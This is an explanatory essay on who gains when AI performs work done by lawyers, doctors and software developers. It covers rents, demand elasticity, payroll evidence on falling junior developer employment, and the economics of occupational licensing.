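# Who Gains When AI Does the Work of Lawyers, Doctors and Software Developers

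## Who can gain when professional work becomes cheap

Lawyers, doctors and software developers sell hours of trained work. Clients pay well for those hours, partly because the training takes years and partly because, in law and medicine, the state allows only licensed people to do the work. AI systems now do a growing share of this work, including drafting contracts, reading medical images and writing code. When a system does in minutes what took a professional an afternoon, the service costs less to produce. Clients may gain through lower prices, or professionals or their employers may charge the old price and keep the savings. Or the company that sells the AI may charge so much for it that little remains for anyone else.

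Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, value the time that people now save by using AI at $2.7 trillion, or 3.4% of GDP. Who gains depends on whether that time is used to increase output, lower prices, cut payroll or give workers more free time.

Economists and AI executives make two claims about where the saving will go. One is that cheap legal, medical and software services will raise living standards, most of all for people who now go without them, and will reduce the pay advantage of high earners. The other is that income will move from professionals to the owners of AI. Both could come true, and several of the people below accept parts of each.

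### Cheaper services or richer owners

The MIT labor economist David Autor makes a detailed case for the first claim in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024). He starts from the price of expertise, which is high when a skill is both necessary and scarce. Computers made information cheap, which raised the value of people who decide what to do with it, such as doctors and lawyers, and eliminated much of the work of clerks and typists. Autor argues that AI could reverse this process because it can support judgment as well as supply facts. With guidance from AI, workers with some training could take on tasks that only doctors, lawyers or software engineers do now. More people could then supply the service, so its price would fall, and so would the premium that elite professionals earn.

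Autor's main example, which does not involve AI, is nurse practitioners. These are nurses with a master's degree who may diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only physicians could once do. Their number in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. Autor attributes part of this growth to information technology but most of it to institutions. Nurses built training programs and won changes in the law against the resistance of the American Medical Association, the doctors' lobby. The example shows that work once reserved for one profession can pass to other people, but also that better tools alone may not be enough. Autor presents his thesis as a claim about what is attainable, not as a forecast.

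The strongest support for the first claim comes from people who now go without professional help. *AI needs cheaper not smarter* (2026), an opinion column in Advisor Perspectives, puts the number of Americans who go to court without a lawyer at 50 million and argues that most of them cannot afford one. A client can hire a lawyer for $2,000 or $100 an hour, but not for $10. Accountants charge $150 to $400 an hour, so a small business owner may skip the advice because the bill would use up any savings the accountant found.

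The best evidence so far on whether AI narrows pay gaps comes from outside the professions. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) describes research by Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and his co-authors on more than 5,000 customer-support agents who received an AI assistant. Productivity rose by 15% overall and by around 30% among the less skilled and less experienced. Agents with the assistant and two months' experience did about as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. These results may not apply to lawyers, and agents who solve more problems per hour do not necessarily earn more. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) does find narrower pay gaps in a formal model of the whole labor market, where law is among the college majors whose skills lose value.

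Leigh, an economist and Australian politician, accepts that pay gaps may narrow but still expects capital to gain most. Capital here means machines, buildings, software and data centers, and shares in the companies that own them. He points out that in earlier technological revolutions, businesses often bought their own equipment. Today a law firm rents its AI from one of a few outside companies. If every bank, retailer and law firm does the same, those few companies could collect fees from businesses across the whole economy.

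Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a more dramatic version of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026. He predicts that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years while the economy grows faster than ever, perhaps by 10–20% a year. He imagines AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps the firms that build on AI taking in about $3 trillion a year, with personal fortunes "well into the trillions". That revenue would slightly exceed the value of the entire time saving that Fan and Nguyen now measure, so his scenario depends on AI doing far more work than it does today. He explicitly assumes systems that can do nearly everything a skilled person can do at a computer.

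Paul Krugman reaches the second claim by a different argument in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026). Data centers require a great deal of capital and employ very few people. Money invested in them is not spent on building houses, factories or offices, which would have created more jobs, so demand for labor falls. Krugman doubts that mass unemployment will follow, but he expects wages to grow more slowly, and possibly to fall after inflation, in a country where workers' share of income was already shrinking. By this argument, investment in AI could hurt lawyers' pay even if AI did none of their work.

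Autor and Amodei disagree most sharply about how much AI will depend on human workers. Autor thinks AI will mostly help people who already have a foundation of training, just as a how-to video on rewiring a fuse box helps an electrician but endangers an amateur. Amodei expects AI companies to find each remaining weakness and train it away, often within months, until the systems do whole jobs. He also expects AI to overtake weaker workers first, while Autor expects it to help them catch up. Autor was writing in early 2024 and assumed that AI was unreliable with facts and numbers. That assumption now holds up poorly, though his argument about training does not rest on it alone. He also warns that if everyone can do expert work, expertise will pay nothing and most wealth will go to the owners of AI.

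In the economic model in *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), AI reduces wage inequality but increases wealth inequality. The paper uses survey data on British households. Roughly 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income were in occupations where AI could do a large share of the work, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile. The high earners also owned the most wealth and held the largest proportion of it in assets such as company shares. A barrister with a good portfolio might therefore lose income as a worker and gain it back as a shareholder.

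### Tasks, jobs and the demand for labor

Most of this debate depends on the difference between a task and a job. A task is one piece of work, such as reading a scan, while a job is the set of tasks that one person is paid to do. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* uses the example of radiologists, who read scans but also compare them with the patient's history, judge how urgent the findings are, talk to colleagues and sign reports. Predicting that radiologists will lose their jobs because AI can read scans ignores these other tasks.

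The usual statistic in such forecasts is AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. It does not measure jobs lost. The estimates also measure quite different things, as a survey of the field by a Washington think tank makes clear. Equitable Growth's *Navigating the research on the impacts of AI on work* (2026) lists four scores for computer programmers:

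- 94, because the overlap between AI patents and programmers' tasks is greater than for 94% of occupations.
- 1.272, on a relative scale that compares AI's abilities with human ones. Manicurists score 0.034.
- 0.9, because a language model could at least halve the time needed for some 90% of programmers' tasks.
- 0.061, because 6.1% of the queries that users sent to Claude concerned programmers' tasks.

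None of these numbers indicates whether a programmer will earn more next year, or less.

Economists use the task model of automation to study how changes in tasks affect pay. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed much of it, and their 2019 paper, *Automation and New Tasks*, has become a common reference. In the model, production consists of many tasks, and a firm gives a task to a machine when the machine does it more cheaply than a person. This affects the demand for labor in two ways.

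Automation affects demand for labor in two ways. The first is displacement, in which firms need less labor because people no longer do the automated task. The second is productivity. The product costs less to make, so if its price falls, customers buy more of it or spend what they save on something else. Either way, demand rises for the tasks that people still do. Acemoglu and Restrepo add that new technology creates new tasks for people, which they call reinstatement. They attribute slower employment growth in the United States in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

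The labor share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. Most of the rest goes to owners of capital. Workers' total pay equals national income multiplied by the labor share. Suppose automation cuts the labor share from 60% to 54% and raises national income by 10%. Workers' total pay then falls by 1%, because 54% of 110 is 59.4, compared with 60% of 100 before. National income would have to grow by more than about 11% for their total pay to rise.

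Amodei describes the same contest in the history of farming. Better plows made farmers more productive, and their wages rose. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over whole tasks, but a farmer left with a tenth of the old work could do ten times as much of it. In the end machines did almost everything, farm jobs collapsed, and people moved to factories. Amodei bets that AI will block this last step, because a system with general mental abilities will also be good at the new jobs that displaced workers would normally move to. In the task model's terms, productivity would still rise, but the extra demand would be for tasks that machines do too.

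### One will, four ways to divide the saving

Who gains from AI depends a lot on who faces competition. Suppose a lawyer needs five hours to prepare a will and charges $200 an hour, so the client pays $1,000. With AI, the lawyer spends one hour talking to the client and checking the draft, and the AI does the other four hours of work for $10 of computing. The will now costs $210 to produce, a saving of $790.

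Competition among lawyers would pass the saving to the client. A lawyer who kept charging $1,000 would lose business to one who charged $900, and lawyers would keep undercutting each other until the price fell to $210. At that price the lawyer still earns $200 for the hour and the client saves $790.

Now suppose that rivals cannot undercut the lawyer. State law allows only licensed lawyers to do this work, with the stated aim of protecting clients from bad advice, and all the lawyers in one town keep charging the old fee of $1,000. The computing costs $10, so the lawyer keeps $990 for an hour of work. The lawyer would have done it for $200, and economists call the extra $790 a rent, meaning income above what is needed to bring a worker or company into a market. Rents usually exist because something keeps competitors out.

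If the lawyer works for a firm, the firm may get the rent. It charges the client $1,000 because of its reputation, pays the lawyer $200 for an hour's work and keeps $790. The firm can do this only if its clients will not go elsewhere and enough lawyers will accept the going wage.

Finally, suppose that one company sells the only AI that can write a reliable will. Lawyers and law firms compete, but they all need this product. It saves a lawyer four hours per will, worth $800, so a lawyer will pay up to $800 to use it. The AI supplier charges $800, spends $10 on computing and keeps $790. The client still pays $1,000 and the lawyer still earns $200 an hour.

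| Who keeps the $790 | Client pays | Lawyer gets | Law firm gets | AI supplier gets | Lawyer's share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | $210 | $200 | $0 | $10 | 95% |
| Lawyer | $1,000 | $990 | $0 | $10 | 99% |
| Law firm | $1,000 | $200 | $790 | $10 | 20% |
| AI supplier | $1,000 | $200 | $0 | $800 | 20% |

The technology is the same in all four rows, and so is the exposure score that any researcher would give the lawyer. Mixed outcomes are likely. If a second AI supplier offered an equally good product, competition would push the $800 down toward $10, and the saving would go to the next party in line that had some protection from rivals.

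The last column shows the labor share for this example. It was 100% before AI, when the whole $1,000 paid for the lawyer's time. It stays high when the gains go to the client, even though the lawyer now gets $200 per will instead of $1,000. A high labor share therefore doesn't prove that a particular group of workers is doing well.

In the second row, protected lawyers used to earn $100,000 for 500 hours of work on 100 wills, and now earn $99,000 for 100 hours. They gain 400 free hours, but they earn money from those hours only if they can sell them to other clients. If a few lawyers take all the wills and the others find no other work, those few get rich at their colleagues' expense. The same problem applies on a larger scale to the $2.7 trillion of time savings in the IMF paper.

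### How many more wills

The examples so far keep the number of wills the same. But at $210, some people who would never have paid $1,000 will buy a will. Someone who would have paid at most $400 is $190 better off, a gain that the $790 does not include. These gains are the main support for the first claim, and they depend entirely on the price falling. In the last three rows of the table, the price stays at $1,000, so nobody who went without a will before gets one.

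Extra sales are also the lawyers' best hope. Each will takes one hour where it used to take five, so lawyers' total hours rise only if they sell more than five times as many. Whether they do depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. If the elasticity is the same number *e* at every price, then

wills sold after ÷ wills sold before = (old price ÷ new price)^*e* = (1,000 ÷ 210)^*e* = 4.76^*e*

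This ratio reaches 5 when *e* is just above 1.03. The threshold would be exactly 1 if computing were free, because the price would then fall to a fifth, as the hours do. The $10 computing cost raises it slightly.

Small differences in elasticity can greatly change how much work lawyers have. Suppose they sold 100 wills at the old price and spent 500 hours on them, and the price then falls to $210. With an elasticity of 0.5, they sell 218 wills and work 218 hours, less than half as many as before. With an elasticity of 1.5, they sell about 1,040 wills and work about twice as many hours as before, and their hourly rate would probably rise too.

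People who expect the second outcome often cite William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that a more efficient steam engine had increased coal consumption. QOSHE's *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants* (2026) reports an economist's view that AI will do the same for the professions. Jevons's paradox describes what happens when demand is elastic enough, but it gives no reason to think that demand for any given service is that elastic. Autor thinks the demand for health care, education and computer code is close to limitless, but he also cites farming, which employed about 35% of American workers in 1900 and around 1% in 2022, although Americans do not eat less.

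Demand for wills seems limited, like demand for food and unlike demand for code. An adult needs one will, and perhaps a few revisions. If more than a fifth of the people who will ever want a will already pay a lawyer for one, sales cannot rise fivefold, however low the price, unless people start to revise their wills much more often. Lawsuits, tax advice and contracts may have more room to grow. The fact that 50 million people go to court without a lawyer suggests that some legal services do.

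Demand also affects the price that the sole AI supplier charges. At $800 it sells to the same 100 clients as before, and it may earn more by charging less and selling more. If the elasticity is 1.5, its most profitable price is $430. The client then pays $630, lawyers sell 200 wills, and the supplier makes $84,000, compared with $79,000 at $800. Clients therefore get part of the saving even from a monopolist. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) has a related result from a fuller model, which includes an AI provider, the firms that buy from it and their customers. In that model, the provider's profit and the customers' gain always both increase when computing gets cheaper. But if the elasticity is below about 1.27, the sole supplier of AI for wills earns most by charging the full $800, and clients get none of the saving.

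The lawyers do worse than the clients. At the monopolist's price of $430, their work falls from 500 hours to 200. With the same elasticity of 1.5, their hours would have doubled if several AI suppliers had competed on price.

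## Software developers: a profession without a license

Software developers in the United States need no state license, and a company can hand coding to an AI system without asking a regulator. Software employers can therefore change how they work faster than employers in law or medicine. The law also allows rivals to undercut developers who keep charging the old price, and beginners to use AI to do an expert's work, as Autor hopes less-trained people will. Cheap AI should therefore be most likely to spread its gains widely in software.

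### Fewer young developers

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, use data from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They first published the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later. The revision follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees.

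The three Stanford economists sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Software developers and accountants are in the most exposed group, lawyers and family doctors in the second, registered nurses in the middle, and plumbers and home health aides in the least exposed.

The sample shows no sign of job losses across the economy. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Employment grew by about 4% even in the most exposed group.

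Between 2022 and 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower in 2026 than if it had kept pace with the rest. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. In the same exposed occupations, employment grew by about 10% among workers aged 35 to 49.

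Roughly half of the 19% gap is growth that exposed jobs missed, and the other half is a fall in employment. The gap covers all exposed occupations, not only developers. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported large declines in employment among developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers. Overfield's personal blog cites the lab's 2025 figure, which put employment among the youngest developers about 20% below its peak.

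Employers produced this gap mainly by hiring fewer people. Young workers became less likely to leave their firms, and this drop was at least as large in exposed occupations as in others. Young developers who already had jobs were therefore no more likely to lose them than before, but new graduates found fewer openings.

The way people use AI seems to matter too. Anthropic publishes data on whether Claude users hand a task over or work through it with the model. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds did worse in occupations where users more often hand tasks over, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation (a typical gap between occupations) in how often they do so. The link weakens steadily with age. For workers in their forties, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where people work through tasks with the model.

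Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can learn from textbooks and manuals, and helps workers whose knowledge comes from practice. Computer science graduates have plenty of textbook knowledge but little practical experience. The explanation is plausible, although the effect for textbook knowledge is no longer statistically significant once the economists account for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation.

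### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they cannot yet say whether AI caused the change, and they give several reasons for caution.

Part of the decline began before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose relative to the least exposed ones, by about 13 percentage points by mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. About 13 of those points reverse the pandemic rise, and the other 17 put employment in exposed jobs below its 2018 and 2019 level. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the decline becomes significant only in 2024 with the fullest set of statistical controls, and earlier declines probably had other causes.

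Education is harder to account for. Most jobs exposed to AI employ many graduates, while few of the least exposed jobs do. When the economists compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from 18 points to 9. If AI replaces what people learn at college, this comparison removes part of AI's own effect, and 18 points is the better estimate. If graduates of these years struggled for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, 9 points is closer to the truth. The payroll data alone cannot show which explanation is right.

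The Census Bureau's American Community Survey shows a much smaller gap than the ADP payroll data. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment grew 2.2 points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, and the true difference could be zero. The ADP figure for the same years is 13.2 points. But the gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, the sector that includes software companies, at about 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll data. The survey therefore gives more reason to doubt the claim about young workers in general than the claim about software. The monthly Current Population Survey reaches only 23 to 48 developers aged 22 to 25 in a given month, too few to be much help.

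Software also had other problems in 2022. Interest rates rose from March, a tax change stopped companies from deducting the full cost of software development immediately, and many technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues address this by removing all computer occupations from the data, and the gap for young workers barely changes, from 19.3 points to 19.0. This is good evidence that something beyond the technology slump was affecting young accountants and office clerks. It is much weaker evidence about developers, whose jobs could have suffered from the slump and from AI at the same time. AI most likely explains part of the fall in junior developer jobs, and more of it since 2024 than before.

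### Higher demands under the same job title

In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) compare American job ads for software developers from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after it. The data company Lightcast collected the ads from more than 50,000 sources. The study counts a vacancy as junior if it requires three years' experience or less, and as senior if it requires four or more. Both kinds declined as the post-pandemic hiring boom ended, but junior vacancies fell by 14–15% relative to senior ones. This relative drop was larger than in other computing occupations, and there was none in mechanical engineering.

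Employers also asked for more experience on average, mostly because they raised the requirements for the same job titles. Westby and colleagues separate this effect from a shift toward more senior titles by calculating the average twice, once with the old mix of titles and the new requirements, and once with the new mix and the old requirements. The junior ads that remained put more weight on problem solving, communication and attention to detail, but did not shift toward AI skills.

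Overfield argues that entry-level jobs have changed rather than disappeared. The vacancy study supports the claim that they have changed. But a graduate who needs a first job gains little from an "entry-level" position that requires three years' experience.

The timing raises doubts about AI's role. Junior vacancies fell relative to senior ones almost immediately after November 2022, when the Stanford lab thinks other causes were at work. Westby and colleagues respond that a firm can edit a job ad far more quickly than it can reorganize a team. But they also cite earlier research in which employers raised their requirements when jobs were scarce and lowered them when workers were scarce. The job market for developers was shrinking in 2023, so employers could be choosy with or without AI. The comparison with other computing jobs helps rule out this explanation only if the slump hit those jobs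 as hard.

Since then, demand for developers has partly recovered. The Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, reports that American software development postings rose by almost 15% after late February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent Claude Code, while job postings overall fell by 7%. Occupations highly exposed to AI had lost the most postings between 2022 and 2026, but in the year to May 2026 they generally recovered the most.

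Developer postings rose from about 63% of their February 2020 level in early 2025 to 72.5% in mid-2026, so they have regained roughly a quarter of what they lost. Postings overall are about where they were in February 2020.

Senior roles made up 71% of the increase in developer ads between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37%, with some jobs counted in both. Indeed Hiring Lab reads this as growing demand for experienced people who can work with AI. The 71% figure is hard to interpret without knowing the senior share of ads in May 2025, because if that share was already 71%, junior ads grew just as fast. Given the payroll data, though, employers are more likely replacing experienced developers who leave, or adding more of them, while still avoiding beginners.

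Another way to find AI's effect is to compare firms that buy it with firms that do not. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), a study by the corporate-card company Ramp and the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, links firms' AI spending to their staffing. Spending records measure adoption more directly than exposure scores, but firms choose when to buy AI. A fast-growing company may both hire more people and spend more on software, so a link between AI spending and hiring would not prove that AI created the jobs. A company that plans to cut costs may buy AI and freeze hiring together, and AI would then be wrongly blamed for the freeze. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that firms may change their hiring before they adopt AI, because they expect to need fewer people, and that one firm's use of AI can affect jobs at its competitors.

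### Faster coding and finished software

Westby and colleagues cite research in which AI assistance made developers considerably more productive, often with large gains on the tasks that less experienced people do. They also cite a field study of open-source projects suggesting that AI may slow experienced developers on complex work. That study tested earlier tools, so its result may no longer hold.

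A large gain in coding speed can bring a much smaller gain in finished software, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose each new release of a program takes 100 hours, of which 40 go to coding and 60 to planning, reviewing, testing and talking to users. If AI makes coding four times as fast and changes nothing else, the 40 hours fall to 10 and the release takes 70 hours. The same team can then make 100 ÷ 70 ≈ 1.43 times as many releases. Even if coding took no time, the team could make only 100 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.67 times as many as before.

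The 40 hours are an assumption, but the general pattern fits research cited by Westby and colleagues, which finds that senior developers spend much of their time finding information, helping colleagues and sitting in meetings. As AI produces more code, the scarce resource becomes people who can tell whether the code is good, and they are usually experienced. This would explain why employers want senior developers while cutting back on the beginners who used to write the simple parts.

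It also means further gains depend on AI taking over the other 60 hours. If that happens, senior developers will face the competition that juniors face now.

### Who has gained so far

Users of software should have gained the most, since no license protects developers from competition. The payroll and vacancy studies cannot show whether users did, because they contain no data on software prices. Price data would also miss some gains, such as fixes to existing programs and software that banks, retailers and hospitals write for their own use.

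A bank that pays fewer in-house developers to maintain its systems keeps the savings unless competition forces it to lower its fees. Software companies are in a similar position, and they have little reason to lower prices for customers who would find it costly to switch to another product.

Experienced developers have kept their jobs and have more openings to choose from, but their salaries have changed little. In the ADP data, base pay after inflation differs little between occupations more and less exposed to AI, at any age. People who stayed at the same firm got slightly smaller raises in exposed jobs, and older workers who changed firms got slightly higher starting pay.

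Young developers were a small exception. For a time after ChatGPT's release, their pay grew somewhat faster than their older colleagues' pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that this may be a statistical effect, because if firms stop hiring their lowest-paid juniors, the average pay of those who remain rises even when nobody gets a raise.

Base pay also leaves out bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of a senior developer's income at a technology firm, so senior developers' gains could be bigger than the payroll data show. The economists offer two other reasons for the flat salaries. Wages may adjust slowly, or AI may raise pay by removing simple tasks and leaving people the difficult ones, and at the same time lower pay by taking over tasks that only experts could do.

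Employers are the most likely winners so far. If AI lets a company's developers make twice as many changes to its programs for the same pay, each change costs half as much in wages, and the company keeps the difference, minus the fees it pays to AI suppliers. A company that hires fewer junior developers also saves their salaries. But this conclusion is inferred from pay and hiring, because the studies do not measure profit margins. Changes to a program also bring in no revenue by themselves, so a company that makes twice as many without selling more software may gain very little.

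The clearest losers are people who have not yet been hired. They do not appear in layoff figures, and those who find work in another field do not count as unemployed. Westby and colleagues warn that they could earn less for years, as happened to earlier graduates who entered a bad job market.

### Where senior developers come from

Fewer junior jobs now could also mean fewer senior developers later. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026) write that many white-collar careers begin with intellectually mundane tasks. Junior lawyers start in much the same way. In software, these tasks include fixing small bugs, writing tests and making minor changes to a program that someone else designed.

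*Who Will Become the Next Senior* (2026) reports interviews with junior and senior developers. The seniors said they had learned mostly through what one of them called "development grunt work", without much formal training. That developer said AI tools had taken over these tasks at his startup with no measurable loss of productivity. The interviews with juniors suggest that relying on AI at university can also keep students from acquiring the skills seniors expect. These accounts come from a limited number of people, but they explain how a firm can lose the work that trains its developers without noticing any harm.

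Training costs make the problem worse. Suppose a junior developer earns $90,000 a year and does routine work worth $70,000 to the firm. Training that person costs the firm a net $20,000 a year, or $60,000 over three years. If AI can do the same work for $5,000 a year, the junior's work is worth only $5,000 to the firm, because that is what it would otherwise pay, and three years of training cost a net $255,000.

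A firm that pays to train a developer can recover the money only if the developer stays and accepts less than other employers would pay. A rival that has trained nobody can offer the full market salary. Every firm would therefore like the others to do the training, and too few may do it, even if all of them will need senior developers in ten years.

The effect would take a long time to appear. Imagine an industry that hires 1,000 juniors a year, of whom 60% become senior after five years and then work for another 25. In a steady state it has

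senior developers = juniors hired per year × share who become senior × years as a senior = 1,000 × 0.6 × 25 = 15,000

If hiring falls by a fifth and stays there, the number of seniors doesn't change for five years. After that, 480 people become senior each year while 600 retire. Ten years after the cut there are 14,400 seniors, 4% fewer than at the start, and the number settles at 12,000 after thirty years. If hiring recovers after only five years, the industry still lacks 600 seniors for about two decades, until the people it failed to hire would have retired. If firms wait until a shortage raises senior pay before they hire more juniors, those juniors will take another five years to become senior.

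*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) compares several models of how AI affects careers and finds that any model in which junior hires later become seniors predicts this delayed decline. A second prediction is that, if people learn to judge work by first doing it, seniors who skipped the early years will be worse at checking what AI produces, even if there are enough of them. Fields that lost their entry-level jobs first should then be the first to have weaker mid-career staff. Software would be one of the earliest places to look for this, but developers who started after 2022 are only now approaching mid-career.

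Other models predict no such loss. *Execution and Evaluation* describes Ide and Talamàs (2025) as treating each person's knowledge as fixed, so in their model automating beginners' tasks does not reduce the later supply of experts. That assumption looks too strong for software, given how the senior developers in the interviews say they learned. A better reason for optimism is that developers do not need an employer or a license to practice. They can build and publish their own programs, using AI that both writes and explains code, and firms could later hire them based on that work.

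A shortage would also shift gains to senior developers already in the profession, who could charge more, much as if a licensing law had kept newcomers out. This would last only as long as they were still needed to check AI's work.

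## Occupational licensing in the United States

An occupational license is a government credential that gives one person the legal right to do a particular job. Every state requires one for lawyers, surgeons and barbers. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 20% of American workers hold a license, twice the share who belong to a union. Licensing limits who may practice law or medicine, but no law limits who may write code, so software firms could end a shortage of senior developers by training more of them.

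### How a license works

Applicants for a license usually have to complete training, pass an exam and pay a fee. *How Occupational Licensing Requirements Affect Access to Middle-Skills Pathways* (2026), by R Street, a think tank that favors lighter regulation, reports average requirements of 362 days of education, one exam and almost $300 in fees. Lawyers normally spend three years at law school, and doctors spend four at medical school and then several more in supervised hospital work.

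State law reserves certain tasks for license holders. Payment rules can have the same effect, according to the OECD background paper *Competition and Regulation in the Professions and Occupations* (2024). If insurers pay only when a licensed specialist does the work, few patients will go to anyone else. Some states use milder rules for some jobs. Certification lets anyone do the work but reserves the title for people who meet a standard. Registration only requires workers to notify the state.

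State boards grant licenses, discipline license holders and order unlicensed people to stop practicing. Members of the profession usually hold most of the seats. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a Vanderbilt University law professor who wrote a book criticizing the boards, argues that board members know their own profession well but do not see how much their rules slow down new technology. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), she gives the example of a Tennessee programmer who sold schools and hospitals a face-recognition system that spotted people barred from the premises. The state's board of alarm installers decided that he was installing alarms without a license. He said that getting one would take months, and competitors overtook him in the meantime.

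North Carolina's dentist-dominated dental board ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, a service they sold for less than dentists did. In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled in the resulting case that a board controlled by working members of the profession is exempt from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. The ruling made boards easier to sue but left professionals in charge of them.

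### How licensing spread

In a study revised in June 2026, Carollo and colleagues recorded when each state began to regulate more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020. States began with doctors, lawyers and pharmacists in the late 19th century. Licensing laws covered about 6% of workers in 1950 and cover more than 20% now. If states had passed no new laws after 1950, the growth of occupations that already needed a license would have raised that share only to about 12%. States have permanently repealed fewer than 5% of the laws, often after the trade had almost disappeared, as with horseshoers and watchmakers.

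To explain this growth, the economists model a politician who cares about two things:

politician's payoff = contributions from professional associations + ψ × public welfare

The number ψ measures how much weight the politician gives to the public. Associations contribute because a training requirement raises their members' pay. It does so by keeping some people out of the occupation, and it may also make clients willing to pay more for better work. Leaving aside license fees, the model gives

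rise in pay = (ε × V + σ × C) ÷ (ε + σ)

V is the percentage by which the training raises what clients will pay, and C is its cost to workers as a percentage of their earnings. ε measures how easily clients switch to other services, and σ measures how easily workers switch occupations. The public gains only if V is greater than C.

A pay rise alone therefore cannot show whether a license is good for the public. Suppose ε and σ are equal. Training that costs workers 20% of their earnings and is worthless to clients then raises pay by 10%. So does training that costs 5% of earnings and raises what clients will pay by 15%. The public loses in the first case and gains in the second.

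Professional associations tend to want stricter rules than the public needs, because the training is usually less of a burden for their members than for newcomers. Many laws also exempt people already in the trade from some or all of the requirements.

Carollo and colleagues find evidence for both motives. States are more likely to regulate work that is complex, involves close contact with the public or can do serious harm if someone makes a mistake. A one-standard-deviation increase in any of these raises the probability of regulation by 7 to 9 percentage points. This fits the view that licenses protect clients.

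But between 1870 and 1940, states were also more likely to regulate an occupation when its native-born workers faced more competition from immigrants. Even a huge inflow, one extra immigrant for every native worker over five years, raised the chance of regulation by only about 11%.

Lobbying seems to have had a larger effect. In nine major occupations, the probability that a state regulated the work rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of the founding of a state professional association. The economists name six occupations with a clear jump, including accountants, nurses and dentists but not lawyers or physicians, so this evidence is weaker for the two professions that matter most here.

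In a story from 1952, possibly invented, a governor asks the members of a trade whether they want a license to protect the public or to create a monopoly, and their spokesman answers, "A little of each."

### How much of the extra pay is rent

Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets suspected that much of doctors' income was rent. In *Incomes in the Five Professions* (1954), a chapter of a study first published in 1945, they call the professions a "noncompeting group", partly because many young people could not afford the training. Doctors earned about a third more than dentists, and longer training explained only about half of the difference. Friedman and Kuznets blamed much of the rest on the difficulty of getting into medicine.

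Later economists compared workers across the whole labor market. Kleiner and Krueger (2008), in *The Prevalence and Effects of Occupational Licensing*, estimate that a license raises pay by about 15%, roughly as much as a union does, but does not narrow pay gaps as unions do. Kleiner and Krueger (2013), in *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, estimate an 18% difference in pay for licensing and a much smaller one for certification. This suggests that licensing raises pay more by shutting out competitors than by providing a credential.

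Other estimates are lower. Hartley and Kleiner (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, find an earnings gain of 6–19% in data from 44 countries. The OECD reports a European study that found a 4% gain and attributed about a third of it to restricted entry and the rest to the license signaling competence. Gittleman, Klee and Kleiner, in *Analyzing the Labor Market Outcomes of Occupational Licensing*, leave open whether American license holders earn more because of restricted supply or their reputation.

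People who obtain licenses may differ from those who do not, so *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) compares the same occupation in different states. Dental assistants, for example, need a license in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. Licensing an occupation raises hourly pay by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but cuts employment by 29%. Clients therefore get about 27% fewer hours of the service (0.71 × 1.03 ≈ 0.73).

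Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensing reduces the value that workers and clients get from an occupation by about 12%. Workers bear 70% of this loss because their higher pay covers only about 60% of the cost of the extra training. The average newcomer therefore does not gain from licensing. The people who gain are those already in the occupation when the law passed, if it exempted them from the training.

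These results provide little evidence about doctors and lawyers, because every state licenses them, leaving none for comparison. Kleiner and Soltas extend their estimates to such occupations and estimate that licensing raises what clients are willing to pay by 50%, enough to make it worthwhile overall. But they extrapolated that figure from jobs like dental assistant and security guard.

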